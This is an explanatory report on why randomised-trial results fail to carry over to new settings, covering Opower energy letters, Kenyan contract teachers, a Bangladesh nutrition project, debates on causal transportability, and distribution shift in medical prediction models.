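Opower's Home Energy Report is a two-page letter that compares a household's energy use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in houses of similar size, and gives tips for using less. Electricity utilities pay for the letters and put their own names on them. Leaving some households off a mailing list at random is easy, so nearly every utility's programme is also a randomised trial. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) collects the results of 111 of these trials, covering 8.57 million households at 58 utilities,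 about one American household in twelve. The letters reduced electricity use by an average of 1.31% in their first year.

### What the first ten trials predicted

Allcott had detailed records on the 508,000 households in the first ten trials, including past energy use, type of heating, and house size. Allcott had only average characteristics for the 101 later sites, and used the early trials to predict the average saving there, once with a linear outcome model and once by reweighting.

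| | Reduction in electricity use |
|---|---|
| First ten sites, measured | 1.67% |
| Later 101 sites, predicted by the linear model | 1.92% |
| Later 101 sites, predicted by reweighting | 1.66% |
| Later 101 sites, measured | 1.26% |

In a national programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. Adjusting with the linear model gave worse predictions than making no adjustment. Homes with electric heating save about one percentage point more than others, and the later sites had more of these homes, so the model predicted larger savings there although the true effect was smaller. Its predictions for individual sites were not positively correlated with the actual results.

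The first trials found larger savings than most later ones, even though this should have been an easy case for transport. The letters were almost the same everywhere, only 0.6% of households opted out in the first year, and the ten sites were spread around the country and had results that looked consistent. Each of the first 11 trials found a saving of at least 1.34%, but 67 of the next 100 found less than that.

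### Why household data did not close the gap

Opower's founders approached between 50 and 100 utilities to sign up the first ten. The early partners tended to have richer and more environmentalist customers, who respond more strongly to the letters. For-profit utilities mostly waited until others had shown that the programme worked, and their customers saved less, perhaps because they pay less attention to what the utility sends them. Managers also tended to start with their heaviest users, who have more to save, and to add other customers later. On average, the saving fell by 0.09 percentage points with each further trial at the same utility.

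Allcott calls this site selection bias, meaning that effects at the experimental sites differ systematically from effects at the sites where someone wants to use the results.

In a selection diagram, the letter, the household's characteristics, and a third variable (the local culture and the customers' relationship with their utility) each have an arrow to electricity use. S points to both the household characteristics and the third variable. Holding the household characteristics fixed blocks the path through them but leaves the path through the third variable open, so these characteristics are not an S-admissible set. Adding the third variable would make the set S-admissible, if nothing else differed.

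The third variable is a site-level effect modifier, meaning that everyone at a site shares the same value. The first ten trials therefore supply at most ten values, however many households they contain. Household records can't replace these site-level values. In the early data, neighbourhood income, education and hybrid car ownership had no clear relation to how much a household saved, but across all 111 sites, savings were clearly larger at utilities that scored high on an index of income and environmentalism.

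Measuring such characteristics helps only partly. After allowing for differences within utilities, sites that started a year later saved 0.175 points less. Adjusting for the utilities' customers, size, ownership and other energy programmes reduced this gap to 0.122 points, leaving more than two thirds of it unexplained.

In *From Local to Global*, Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2018) found a similar pattern in census data from around the world. They studied whether parents whose first two children are of the same sex are more likely to have a third, and how this affects mothers' employment. With over 100 combinations of country and year, they could compare predictions directly, and country characteristics reduced the errors more than the women's characteristics did. This pattern does not hold everywhere. In *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, Meager (2015) analysed seven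 trials that gave households access to small loans and found that the important characteristic was whether a household already ran a business. The 27% of households that did accounted for almost all the variation between sites.

### Partner selection in microfinance and medicine

In two other fields, Allcott compared organisations that host experiments with those that don't. Of 1,903 microfinance institutions in a global database, 35 had partnered in randomised trials. On average, these partners had 850,000 borrowers, compared with 50,000 for the rest, and were older (22 years, compared with 14). Their average loan was smaller ($580, compared with $1,440).

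Among 4,653 American hospitals, those that had hosted clinical trials were larger, performed more operations, and had lower death rates from heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Two large trials in the 1990s tested surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck, and admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The operation worked fairly well in these trials, and its use nearly doubled. A later study of administrative records found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been the better choice for some patients.

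These comparisons are weaker evidence than the Opower trials, because they show that the hosts differ from other organisations but not that the treatments have different effects there. The direction of any bias isn't obvious either. Microfinance partners probably have fewer borrowers who default, so a scheme to reduce defaults might achieve more at other institutions.

### Counting sites instead of people

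The savings measured at Opower's 111 sites had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points. Some of this variation is noise, since the average standard error at a site was 0.18 points. *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites, in multi-site randomized experiments* (2024) describes the usual correction, which subtracts the variance due to noise from the observed variance. The standard deviation of the true effects is then √(0.45² − 0.18²), or about 0.41 points.

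Suppose researchers choose J sites at random from a large population of sites. If σ is the standard deviation of the true effects and v is the squared standard error at each site, the variance of their average is

(σ² + v) / J.

More households per site reduce only v. More sites reduce both parts.

| Design, using the Opower figures | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 10 sites of the usual size | 0.14 points |
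| 10 sites with four times as many households each | 0.13 points |
| 40 sites with a quarter as many households each | 0.09 points |

The last design has no more households than the first. For predicting effects at new sites, the relevant sample size is therefore closer to 10 than to 508,000. Allcott's two predictions had standard errors of 0.06 and 0.08 points, which accounted for sampling households but not for sampling sites. Even a standard error of 0.14 points would have been too small to explain an error of 0.41 to 0.66 points. That error came mainly from how the sites were selected.

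With too few sites, researchers also can't separate the effect of one site-level modifier from that of another. Suppose the reports cut energy use by 2% at a cooperative in an environmentalist area and by 1% at a for-profit utility in a less environmentalist area. If the effects of cooperative ownership and environmentalism add up and neither reduces savings, a for-profit utility in an environmentalist area could save anything from 1% to 2%. Another million households at the same two utilities wouldn't narrow this range, but a third utility that differed from one of them only in ownership or only in environmentalism would.

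### Models of the variation between sites

A hierarchical model jointly estimates the average effect and how much the effect varies between sites. *Bayesian hierarchical analysis of a multifaceted program against extreme poverty* (2021) sets out a simple version, in which each site's estimate is normally distributed around that site's true effect, and the true effects are normally distributed around an overall mean τ with standard deviation σ. The model moves each site's estimate towards τ by a fraction v/(v + σ²) of the distance, where v is the estimate's sampling variance. For a typical Opower site this fraction is 0.18²/(0.18² + 0.41²), or 16%, so an estimate of 2.5% would become 2.3%.

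Such a model also gives a range for the savings at a new site. With a mean of 1.31% and a standard deviation of 0.41 percentage points, about 95% of sites should have true savings between 0.5% and 2.1%.

In the microcredit trials the average pull was about 60%, and Meager concluded that the sites were reasonably informative about one another. But a strong pull can result from noisy trials as well as from similar effects. The range for a new site also relies on that site coming from the same distribution as the old ones. A hierarchical model of Opower's first ten trials would have centred its predictions on the early average, which was too high for later sites.

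An analyst can add site-level characteristics to the model, but there are usually more characteristics than sites. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, calculate the full range of target effects that are consistent with the source trials under stated restrictions. They tested this on seven microcredit trials, using six to predict the effect on household revenues in the seventh. Their model had nine site-level terms, built from interest rates, loan sizes and how lenders promoted the loans. Six sites give five independent comparisons, so the effects of at least four combinations of those terms remain unknown even with unlimited data from each site.

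For Bosnia, capping the size of each term and assuming that higher interest rates don't increase the benefit of credit left a range about 4,390 revenue units wide. A further assumption, that no squared term or interaction matters more than any single characteristic, narrowed the range to between 37 and 127 units. The actual trial found 80. For Morocco, where the trial found 81, the same assumptions did not settle whether the effect was positive. Morocco's lending conditions were much further from those in the other trials. The result for Bosnia is encouraging, but nearly all of its precision came from an assumption that can't be tested with only six sites.

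### Sampling sites at random

If researchers draw enough sites at random, differences between them average out and site selection bias disappears, even if the researchers don't know which characteristics matter. By the formula above, the average effect across ten random Opower sites would typically have differed from the overall mean by about 0.14 points. In Allcott's simulations with the 111 trials, random samples predicted better than the sites that had joined first, until nearly all the sites were in the sample.

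Sites chosen for an experiment can refuse to take part. Organisers of an American job-training evaluation in the 1980s had hoped to select sites at random, but of the 200 they approached, only 16 eventually agreed. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) recommends dividing the population of sites into strata by their likely effect modifiers, sampling at random within each stratum, and replacing any site that declines with another from the same stratum. This reduces the bias from refusals but can't remove it if the sites that refuse differ in ways nobody recorded. Allcott also suggests making more effort to persuade reluctant partners.

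Replacing trials with cheaper observational studies at more sites would not have helped Opower. At the first ten sites, a comparison of energy use before and after the letters gave a saving of 2.92%, whereas the trials found 1.67%. The error in the before-and-after comparison is larger than the error from transporting the trial results to other sites.

### Choosing varied sites deliberately

When researchers can afford only two or three sites, choosing them at random can easily produce an unrepresentative set. In the NJ Acts workshop *Designing Multi-Site Studies for External Validity* (2026), the political scientist Naoki Egami teaches an alternative called synthetic purposive sampling. Researchers choose varied sites so that each site they leave out closely resembles a weighted average of the chosen ones. For example, sites where 20% and 80% of homes have electric heating can together represent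 a site with 50%, but not one with 95%.

Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues (2024), in *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem*, match each target to the most similar experimental site and choose the k sites that minimise the total distance between targets and their matches. They show that when effects may vary greatly across sites, relying on the nearest site protects better against the worst case than averaging several sites, although averaging would reduce noise.

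In *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024) choose the sites whose results should most improve later decisions, given prior beliefs about how effects vary. They base those beliefs partly on an economic model. They applied this method to a programme that helps migrant workers in South Asia send money home by mobile phone. In their calculations, experimenting in one randomly chosen site would barely improve decisions. Experimenting where they expected the largest effects and assuming the same effects elsewhere could leave people worse off than running no further experiment. They also found that each additional site adds less than the one before, and that under a fixed budget, more sites mean less statistical power at each.

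The methods can select different sites. Montiel Olea and colleagues compared them on 41 migration routes in Bangladesh, using 13 characteristics such as distance and household income. For a single experiment, synthetic purposive sampling and the nearest-site method both selected the route from Pabna to Dhaka, while the method of Gechter and colleagues selected Noakhali to Dhaka. For two experiments, each method selected a different pair. The comparison can't show which choice is best because it used the routes' characteristics, not measured effects.

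All these methods need planners to know beforehand which characteristics modify the effect. Opower's first ten sites varied in characteristics that might have mattered, but predictions based on them were still wrong. The method in Bouyamourn (2025), *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts*, only requires researchers to name the direction in which they fear the target will differ, such as poorer schools than those available for the study. An algorithm then picks the sites that minimise the worst error from a shift in that direction. In simulations based on a class-size experiment in Tennessee and a microcredit trial in Morocco, this reduced both bias and average error. However, the simulated shifts were of the kind the method guards against, so they don't show how it performs when researchers name the wrong direction.

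### When an unrepresentative pilot is the better choice

A small first study may only need to show whether a treatment deserves a larger trial. Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026), in *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes*, model a pilot that leads to a follow-up trial only if its result is statistically significant. The best pilot has the same mix of people as the target population when the budget is large, but recruits from just one group when the budget is small enough. A pilot that small has so much chance error that the main risk is missing a treatment that works. The best group to study is therefore one that is cheap to recruit, likely to respond strongly, and reasonably informative about everyone else.

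Such a pilot tends to overstate the effect in the wider population. Before Opower existed, psychologists tested the idea behind its letters by hanging neighbour comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb. According to Allcott, the effects were three to six times as large as in Opower's first ten trials.

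## Contract teachers in Kenya and a nutrition programme in Bangladesh

Opower's letters were almost identical at every utility, so the predictions failed because customers and utilities differed from place to place. Many programmes are harder to copy because they depend on the people who run them. In Kenya, a charity and the government ran the same teacher-hiring scheme at the same time in randomly chosen schools, and the charity's version appears to have worked better.

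In an earlier Kenyan trial organised by a charity, parent-teacher associations hired novice teachers on short-term contracts. Duflo, Dupas and Kremer, in *School Governance, Teacher Incentives, and Pupil-Teacher Ratios*, report that these teachers earned about a quarter of a civil-service teacher's pay, missed one fewer day a week, and had pupils who learned more. In 2009 the Kenyan government announced its own contract-teacher programme, and Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) evaluated the pilot in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*.

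The Kenyan experiment covered a sample of 192 government primary schools with many pupils per teacher, across all eight provinces. A third of the schools received no extra teacher. Another third could hire a contract teacher under the Ministry of Education, and the rest could hire one on an identical contract under World Vision, an international charity. After 17 months, pupils sat tests in English and mathematics. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with intervals calculated from the reported standard errors. An effect of 0.18 would move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th.

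| Effect on test scores | World Vision | Government | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 (−0.20 to 0.26) |
| Adjusted for each school's earlier scores | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 (−0.02 to 0.35) |
| Change over time within each school | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.20 (0.01 to 0.38) |

The gap between the World Vision and government results depends on adjusting for baseline scores. Before the programme began, pupils in the government's schools scored 0.14 above those in the control schools, while pupils in World Vision's schools scored 0.04 above them. Bold and colleagues found no sign of tampering with the random draw, so this imbalance was probably bad luck, and adjusting for it is reasonable. Still, the top row would surprise readers who know only that the programme worked for the charity and failed for the government.

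If the gap is real, reweighting pupils could not have predicted it, because the researchers chose each school's organiser at random and the two groups of schools had similar pupils apart from chance. The organisation willing to host the original trial differed from the one that would later run the programme, as was also true of Opower's early utilities.

### Why the government's teachers achieved less

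Recruitment explains little of the difference in results. About 87% of schools in each group hired a teacher at some point, though the government's schools had one for 11.6 months on average, compared with 13.0 for World Vision's. Two thirds of the government's teachers were friends or relatives of existing teachers or committee members, compared with 37% of World Vision's, but pupils of teachers with these ties improved no less than pupils of other teachers.

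Management differed more. The government paid its teachers an average of three months late, while World Vision paid its teachers two months late. About 85% of the government's teachers worked in schools that had received a monitoring visit, compared with 96% of World Vision's. Each extra month of delay was associated with a test-score gain about 0.06 smaller, so the government's longer delays could account for roughly 0.05 of the 0.16 gap.

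A dispute with the teachers' union may also have weakened the contracts' effect on motivation. In October 2010, four months into the pilot, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The union sued and went on strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent. The agreement did not cover the teachers in the experiment, but they may have expected it to. A short-term contract motivates teachers only if they believe that keeping the job depends on doing it well. About 38% of the government's teachers said the union had represented their interests, compared with 15% of World Vision's.

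Pupils of teachers who felt represented gained about 0.2 less. The share of teachers who felt represented was only 23 percentage points higher among the government's teachers, so this contributes about 0.23 × 0.2, or 0.05, to the gap between the two organisers. Bold and colleagues overstate the contribution when they write that it accounts almost exactly for the gap.

Their other evidence is better. In the government's schools, the programme's effect was about 0.29 lower where the teacher had been in contact with the union, and 0.26 lower where one of the 18,000 contract teachers also worked. World Vision's schools showed no such pattern. The researchers therefore attribute about half the gap to the political backlash. But nobody randomised contact with the union, and neither figure is significant at the usual 5% level.

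The government's version might have worked if it had been designed differently. The researchers also varied teachers' pay, who did the hiring, and whether the school's management committee was trained to oversee the teacher. With higher pay, central hiring and a trained committee, the government's programme raised scores by 0.53. Without the training, the estimate was −0.25. Each figure comes from about four schools, so neither is strong evidence, but the national programme most resembled the version without training.

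Governments do not always fail at this. Bold and colleagues cite Kenya's national deworming campaign, which the government ran successfully after a charity's trial.

### Who decides what a child eats

In their 2012 book *Evidence-Based Policy*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie describe a nutrition programme in Bangladesh that taught the wrong people. The Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project in India, widely regarded as a success, had given extra food to undernourished children and taught mothers about nutrition. The Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project followed its model in the 1990s, with disappointing results.

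Cartwright and Hardie's explanation is that mothers in Tamil Nadu largely controlled their children's food, whereas in rural Bangladesh men usually did the shopping and a mother-in-law often decided who ate what, so mothers there could not always do what they had been taught. Some families also replaced ordinary meals with the project's food instead of supplementing them. On this account, "teaching mothers improves children's nutrition" was true in Tamil Nadu but not in Bangladesh. A more general principle may have been true in both places: teaching the people who buy the food and share it out helps, if they care about the child.

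Save the Children UK reported that children in the project areas were no better nourished than children elsewhere, but the project's defenders objected to the comparison. In *Assessing interventions to improve child nutrition*, White and Masset (2007) used statistical matching to build a new comparison group. They also found no substantial improvement in nutrition, and they identified the focus on mothers as one of several weak links. Their evaluation supports Cartwright and Hardie's explanation, but that explanation came after the event, and nobody had randomly assigned villages to programmes that taught either mothers or whole households.

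Later research in Bangladesh suggests that control over food is only part of the answer. *Combining Intensive Counseling by Frontline Workers with a Nationwide Mass Media Campaign* (Menon, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016), a randomised evaluation, found that intensive counselling greatly improved how families fed young children but did not make the children grow more. Those families evidently could act on the advice, and something else was missing. Money is one candidate. *Mobile-Based Nutrition Counseling and Unconditional Cash Transfers* cites another trial in rural Bangladesh, in which cash combined with nutrition education lowered the rate of stunted growth by 7.3 percentage points.

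The Communication Initiative, a website on health communication, describes a later maternal nutrition programme in Bangladesh that deliberately involved husbands and mothers-in-law. The programme did many other things too, so we can't tell from its success how much involving relatives mattered.

### From "it worked somewhere" to "it will work here"

Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton draw a general criticism from such cases. They write in *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials* (2018) that a well-run trial shows that a treatment worked somewhere, and that it is a long way from there to "It will work here". The trial's rigour does not make that inference any safer.

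Their main paper, *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, explains why. Most causes need support factors, without which they do nothing. A television left on can burn a house down, but only with something like faulty wiring and material that catches fire. In this report's notation, their equation for a person's outcome is

Y = θ(w) X + other causes,

where w stands for the support factors and θ(w) is the effect of the treatment on someone who has them.

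Support factors are effect modifiers, but an effect that needs several of them at once is less likely to carry over to a new setting. Suppose a programme works only where three factors are present, and each is present in 80% of source villages and 50% of target villages. If the factors are independent, all three occur together in 51% of source villages and 12.5% of target villages. The average effect falls by about three quarters, although each factor is only about a third less common.

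Deaton and Cartwright's deeper worry is that θ itself may differ because the target setting works on a different causal principle. Pressing a toaster's lever toasts bread, but pressing a car's accelerator, which is also a lever, doesn't. Reweighting can't correct for this because it assumes that the same equation governs both settings.

They accept that some results carry over to new settings, but reject the habit of assuming that a result will do so unless someone proves otherwise. Cash payments to parents who send their children to school have raised attendance in many countries, because parents want money and have little objection to their children being educated, there are schools nearby, and somebody competent runs the scheme. Even so, of 29 estimates they cite, four did not show the expected increase, and the range runs from −8 to +38 percentage points.

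### Can a selection diagram represent a missing support factor?

Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, agrees with much of this but is puzzled that Deaton and Cartwright want researchers to combine trials with theory and other evidence, yet offer no language for doing so. Selection diagrams and the methods for combining datasets provide one. In a selection diagram, a support factor is another variable with an arrow to the outcome, and an S marks it if it may differ in the target setting.

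Deaton and Cartwright had objected that this requires a complete and correct causal structure, which randomised trials were designed to do without. Pearl replies that the two kinds of knowledge are different. Researchers may have no idea why people choose a treatment but know a good deal about how two populations differ, especially as they partly control who enters a trial. Pearl adds that the method is complete, so any other method that avoids one of its assumptions must make a different one.

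This reply is right about the logic. Deaton and Cartwright themselves recommend Pearl and Bareinboim's work, with caveats, and say its theorems support their own point about how many outside assumptions a transfer needs. But the algorithm is complete only relative to the diagram it is given. Suppose that after the first Kenyan trial an analyst had drawn arrows from contract to effort and from effort to learning, with an S pointing only to pupils' characteristics. The algorithm would have returned a formula that was correct for that diagram but wrongly predicted that the government's teachers would succeed.

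A diagram therefore helps only if someone thinks to mark where the settings might differ, but an S can mark that place without naming the difference. A planner in Bangladesh who had never heard of the role of mothers-in-law could still have asked whether a mother's knowledge affects her child's meals there as it does in Tamil Nadu. If unsure, the planner would have drawn an S pointing to the child's meals. The prediction would then have required data from Bangladesh on how meals change when mothers learn more, and a study of a few dozen households might have revealed the problem.

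A planner can't put an S on every variable, and choosing which possible differences between the settings to take seriously requires local knowledge that neither the trial nor the algebra can supply. I don't think Pearl would deny this, but it is most of what worries Deaton and Cartwright.

### Different versions of one treatment

An S that points to the treatment does no damage if it stands for a difference in who takes the treatment, because do(x) overrides people's choices. In Kenya, the difference was in the treatment itself. This difference does matter, but it is easy to mistake for the harmless kind because both can be described as differences in "the treatment".

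But do(x) fixes only what X records. If X records whether a school is assigned a contract teacher, do(x) does not determine whether the teacher is paid on time or believes the contract. Let K be the version of the treatment the school actually gets. The arrows run X → K → outcome, and S points to K. Deleting the arrows into X does not remove the path S → K → outcome, so the difference between settings still affects the outcome.

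If researchers recorded the versions, and no hidden factor affects both the version and the outcome, they can use the cholesterol formula with K in place of cholesterol. Suppose a contract raises scores by 0.25 if teachers believe in it and has no effect if they don't. If 80% of teachers believe in it under the charity and 20% under the government, the average effects are 0.20 and 0.05. The formula gives both averages, but only if researchers recorded whether teachers believed in the contract. It also requires overlap, so it can't predict the effect of a version that never occurred in the source.

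Hernán and VanderWeele (2011), in *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference*, analyse this problem for treatments that people can carry out in many ways, such as "prevention of obesity". The effect of a compound treatment depends on the mix of versions in the population, so an estimate from one population may be wrong for another even if the people are alike. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, had raised the issue earlier, objecting that many studies of weight and mortality do not specify which intervention on body weight they are comparing. Exercise and smoking can both make people thinner, but nobody expects them to have the same effect on how long people live.

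In the terms used for the blood-pressure trials, this is a failure of consistency, the condition that x is the same treatment in both places. Researchers can try to repair it by describing the treatment in more detail, but they can't describe everything, and they need causal knowledge to decide which details matter. One detail that can matter is the trial itself. Ung, VanderWeele and Dahabreh (2025), in *Generalizing and Transporting Causal Inferences from Randomized Trials*, point out that most transport methods assume that taking part in a trial has no effect of its own on the outcome. This assumption is doubtful in development work. Deaton and Cartwright quote the economist Jean Drèze, who has long experience in India, as saying that when a foreign agency arrives to run a trial, "there tends to be a lot going on other than the treatment."

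Describing a treatment in more detail also doesn't help if policymakers can't choose which version they deliver. Kenya's ministry could copy the wording of World Vision's contract, but it couldn't make teachers believe its terms.

### When the effect changes with scale

So far, this report has assumed that each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. When it also depends on other people's treatment, which statisticians call interference, even a trial on a perfect random sample of the target population can give a wrong estimate of a national programme's effect.

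Deaton and Cartwright use the example of cocoa farmers who learn a better way to apply fertiliser. Suppose this method raises a farmer's harvest by 20%, and that each 1% rise in the world's harvest lowers the price by about 2%. In a small trial the price doesn't move, so the treated farmers earn 20% more.

| Invented figures: share of all farmers using the method | Price | Income of users | Income of non-users |
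|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | No change | +20% | No change |
| Half | −17% | −1% | −17% |
| All | −31% | −17% | – |

Users earn 20% more than non-users at every scale of adoption, as long as some non-users remain. A trial that compared the two groups would therefore still show a 20% gain even when half the world's farmers used the method and everyone was poorer than before. The trial's estimate of the harvest is still useful, because it can be combined with a separate estimate of how the price responds to predict the fall in income correctly.

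Pearl and Bareinboim's diagrams don't represent this easily. Deaton and Cartwright note that the framework excludes simultaneous causes, such as supply and price each affecting the other, which are central to economics. The usual diagram also describes one person at a time, with no arrow from one farmer's fertiliser to another's income.

Other effects of scale work through people's behaviour. A voucher for a private school may help one child, but if every family gets one, the children left behind in public schools may be worse off. Interference can also make a programme better. A vaccine given to most of a population protects people who never received it. Where the effects are local, researchers can measure them by randomly varying the share of people treated across areas.

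Political reactions are harder to test, because a country usually has one government and one national teachers' union. Bold and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's "seesaw effect", in which a large reform leads the groups it threatens to undo it. In Kenya, hiring 18,000 contract teachers posed a threat that hiring a few dozen did not. The pilot could detect the union's response only because the government began hiring nationally before the pilot had finished. If the ministry had waited for the results, they might well have looked better, and the backlash would have come afterwards.

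## A skin-cancer predictor used on a different patient population

Many predictions involve no treatment. For example, a hospital may want to use a patient's history and the look of their skin to estimate the chance that they have skin cancer. A model trained on one hospital's records can still be wrong at another, and a causal diagram can help show when this will happen.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simplified diagram of skin cancer. Genetic predisposition and sun exposure cause the disease, which causes two visible signs, A and B. The source and target populations have different skin tones, which changes how sign A appears. S therefore points to sign A in a selection diagram.

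Suppose 10% of patients in both populations have skin cancer. In the source population, sign A appears in 90% of patients with cancer and 10% of those without it. In the target population, the sign is harder to see and appears in only 50% of patients with cancer and 10% of those without it.

| Invented figures, per 1,000 patients | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, with sign A | 90 | 50 |
| Healthy, with sign A | 90 | 90 |
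| Chance of cancer with sign A | 50% | 36% |
| Chance of cancer without sign A | 1.2% | 5.8% |

A model trained on the source population would overestimate the risk for target patients who have the sign and underestimate it almost fivefold for those who don't. The underestimate is probably the more dangerous mistake.

Now suppose the model predicts cancer only from its causes. In both populations, a fifth of patients have the genetic predisposition and heavy sun exposure, and 30% of them have cancer, compared with 5% of everyone else. If genes and sunlight cause cancer in the same way in both populations, the model's risk estimates are also correct in the target population.

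### From effects to predictions

The quantity to transport is now P*(y | z), the chance of outcome y among target patients with features z, instead of P*(y | do(x)). The features don't have to be causes of the outcome. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) gives the example of a model that predicts birth rates partly from the number of storks. Features can also be effects of the outcome, such as signs of cancer. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) point out that using effects as features works only for diagnosis. A forecast of who will develop cancer can't use signs that the cancer hasn't produced yet.

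Nobody intervenes, so all the arrows stay in the diagram. If Z d-separates the outcome from S in the full diagram, then

P*(y | z) = P(y | z),

and Z is an invariant feature set. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, call such a prediction stable and describe it as the predictive counterpart of direct transportability.

In the skin-cancer diagram, the only path from S to the outcome is S → sign A ← cancer. Sign A is a collider, so the path stays blocked as long as the model leaves out sign A. The two causes and sign B form an invariant feature set. If people in the target population also get more sun, S also points to sun exposure, and the model must include sun exposure to block the path S → sun exposure → cancer.

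When researchers don't know whether sign B also looks different in the target, Kostin and colleagues keep two candidates, the causes alone and the causes with sign B. No amount of source data can show which candidates are invariant, because that depends on the target.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Machine-learning researchers usually classify differences between settings by which probabilities change. Butler and colleagues describe four basic types of shift. In the table, x stands for the features and y for the outcome, and each diagram shows the simplest way the shift can arise.

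| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Diagram | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y \| x) | S → x → y | People get more sun |
| Concept shift | P(y \| x) | P(x) | x → y ← S | Pathologists widen the definition of skin cancer |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x \| y) | S → y → x | Cancer is more common but looks the same |
| Shift in anticausal features | P(x \| y) | P(y) | y → x ← S | A sign is harder to see |

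Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), which was discussed earlier as conditional shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), however, uses "conditional shift" for a change in P(x | y).

These names describe patterns in data, and the same pattern can have several causes. An analyst who saw only that the chance of cancer given sign A fell from 50% to 36% might conclude that the disease works differently in the target, when only the sign behaves differently there. Anyone who assumes covariate shift is therefore making a causal claim. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) shows that if the features include effects of the outcome, the assumption holds only if the change of setting does not act directly on those effects.

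Label shift is also a strong causal assumption. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* points out that a disease's prevalence varies between places because the prevalence of its causes varies. If cancer is more common in the target because people get more sun, target patients with cancer will have had more sun than source patients with cancer. P(x | y) then changes for sun exposure but stays the same for the signs.

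Real hospitals often differ in several ways at once. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that all the models tested did worse when moved between institutions. In the test data from Duke University, 36 of 78 masses were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a dataset from the company iCAD. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older.

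Researchers also distinguish problems by how much data they have from the target. In domain adaptation, they have some target data, often features without outcomes, much as Berkowitz and colleagues had a survey of Americans with diabetes but no trial in that population. If they also have some target outcomes, the problem is supervised domain adaptation, which Kostin and colleagues equate with transfer learning. In domain generalisation, they have no target data, perhaps because they don't know which hospitals will use the model, so they depend entirely on assumptions about how settings differ. *Causality matters in medical imaging* warns that without such assumptions, a model's performance in a new setting can be arbitrarily poor.

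### Importance weighting

The standard correction for covariate shift is importance weighting. Researchers multiply the model's error on each source patient by P*(x)/P(x), the weight used in the blood-pressure analyses, and choose the model with the smallest total weighted error.

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, give the formula behind this. If P(y | x) is the same in both settings, the average error of a model h in the target is

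R*(h) = Σ_x Σ_y L(y, h(x)) P(y | x) P*(x),

where L(y, h(x)) is the penalty for predicting h(x) when the outcome is y. Only P*(x) comes from the target, so researchers don't need target outcomes.

Weighting helps a simple model, such as a straight line, fit best where most of the target's patients are, but it can't correct the predicted chance of cancer among patients with the same features. For example, 50% of the source patients with sign A have cancer. If they all get the same weight, the weighted share is still 50%, although the right figure for the target is 36%.

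Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that fails at a second hospital. The inputs look different there, so the investigators try importance weighting, which helps little. The inputs differ because the second hospital's monitoring equipment gives different readings for the same patient, so the investigators should have recalibrated the measurements instead.

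Under label shift, researchers weight each source patient by P*(y)/P(y), the outcome's frequency in the target population divided by its frequency in the source. They can estimate P*(y) without observing outcomes in the target population. Suppose sign A appears in 90% of patients with cancer and 10% of those without it in every population, and 26% of target patients have the sign. If p is the share of target patients with cancer, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.26, so p is 20%. A target patient with the sign therefore has a 0.18/0.26, or 69%, chance of having cancer.

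This calculation can also be wrong. In the original example, 14% of target patients have sign A. An analyst who assumed label shift would estimate that 5% of all target patients have cancer, when the true figure is 10%, and could not detect the error from records of sign A alone.

### Choosing features from a selection diagram

If there are no hidden common causes and S doesn't point to the outcome, a simple rule finds the most informative invariant feature set. The rule is to start with every feature, then remove each direct effect of the outcome that S points to, along with everything downstream of it. Kostin and colleagues note that this set is known as the stable blanket. In the skin-cancer example, it contains both causes and sign B.

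A smaller invariant set can predict poorly. With the causes alone, no patient's estimated risk exceeds 30%, so a rule that picks the likelier diagnosis would classify everyone as healthy and miss all 100 cancers among 1,000 patients. If sign B appears in 80% of the sick and 5% of the healthy in both populations, high-risk patients with sign B have an 87% chance of cancer. A rule that uses the causes and sign B would then detect 48 of the 100 cancers, with 7 false alarms.

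Even with an invariant feature set, the error rate can change. If 60% of target patients were in the high-risk group, the risks of 30% and 5% would still be right, but 20% of patients would have cancer. The rule that classifies everyone as healthy would be wrong twice as often as before.

Jalaldoust and colleagues give a simulated example in which the causes are a stable but mediocre guide:

| Error rate of a model that uses | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
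|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and an unstable feature | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| One effect of the outcome | 3% | 5% | 4% |

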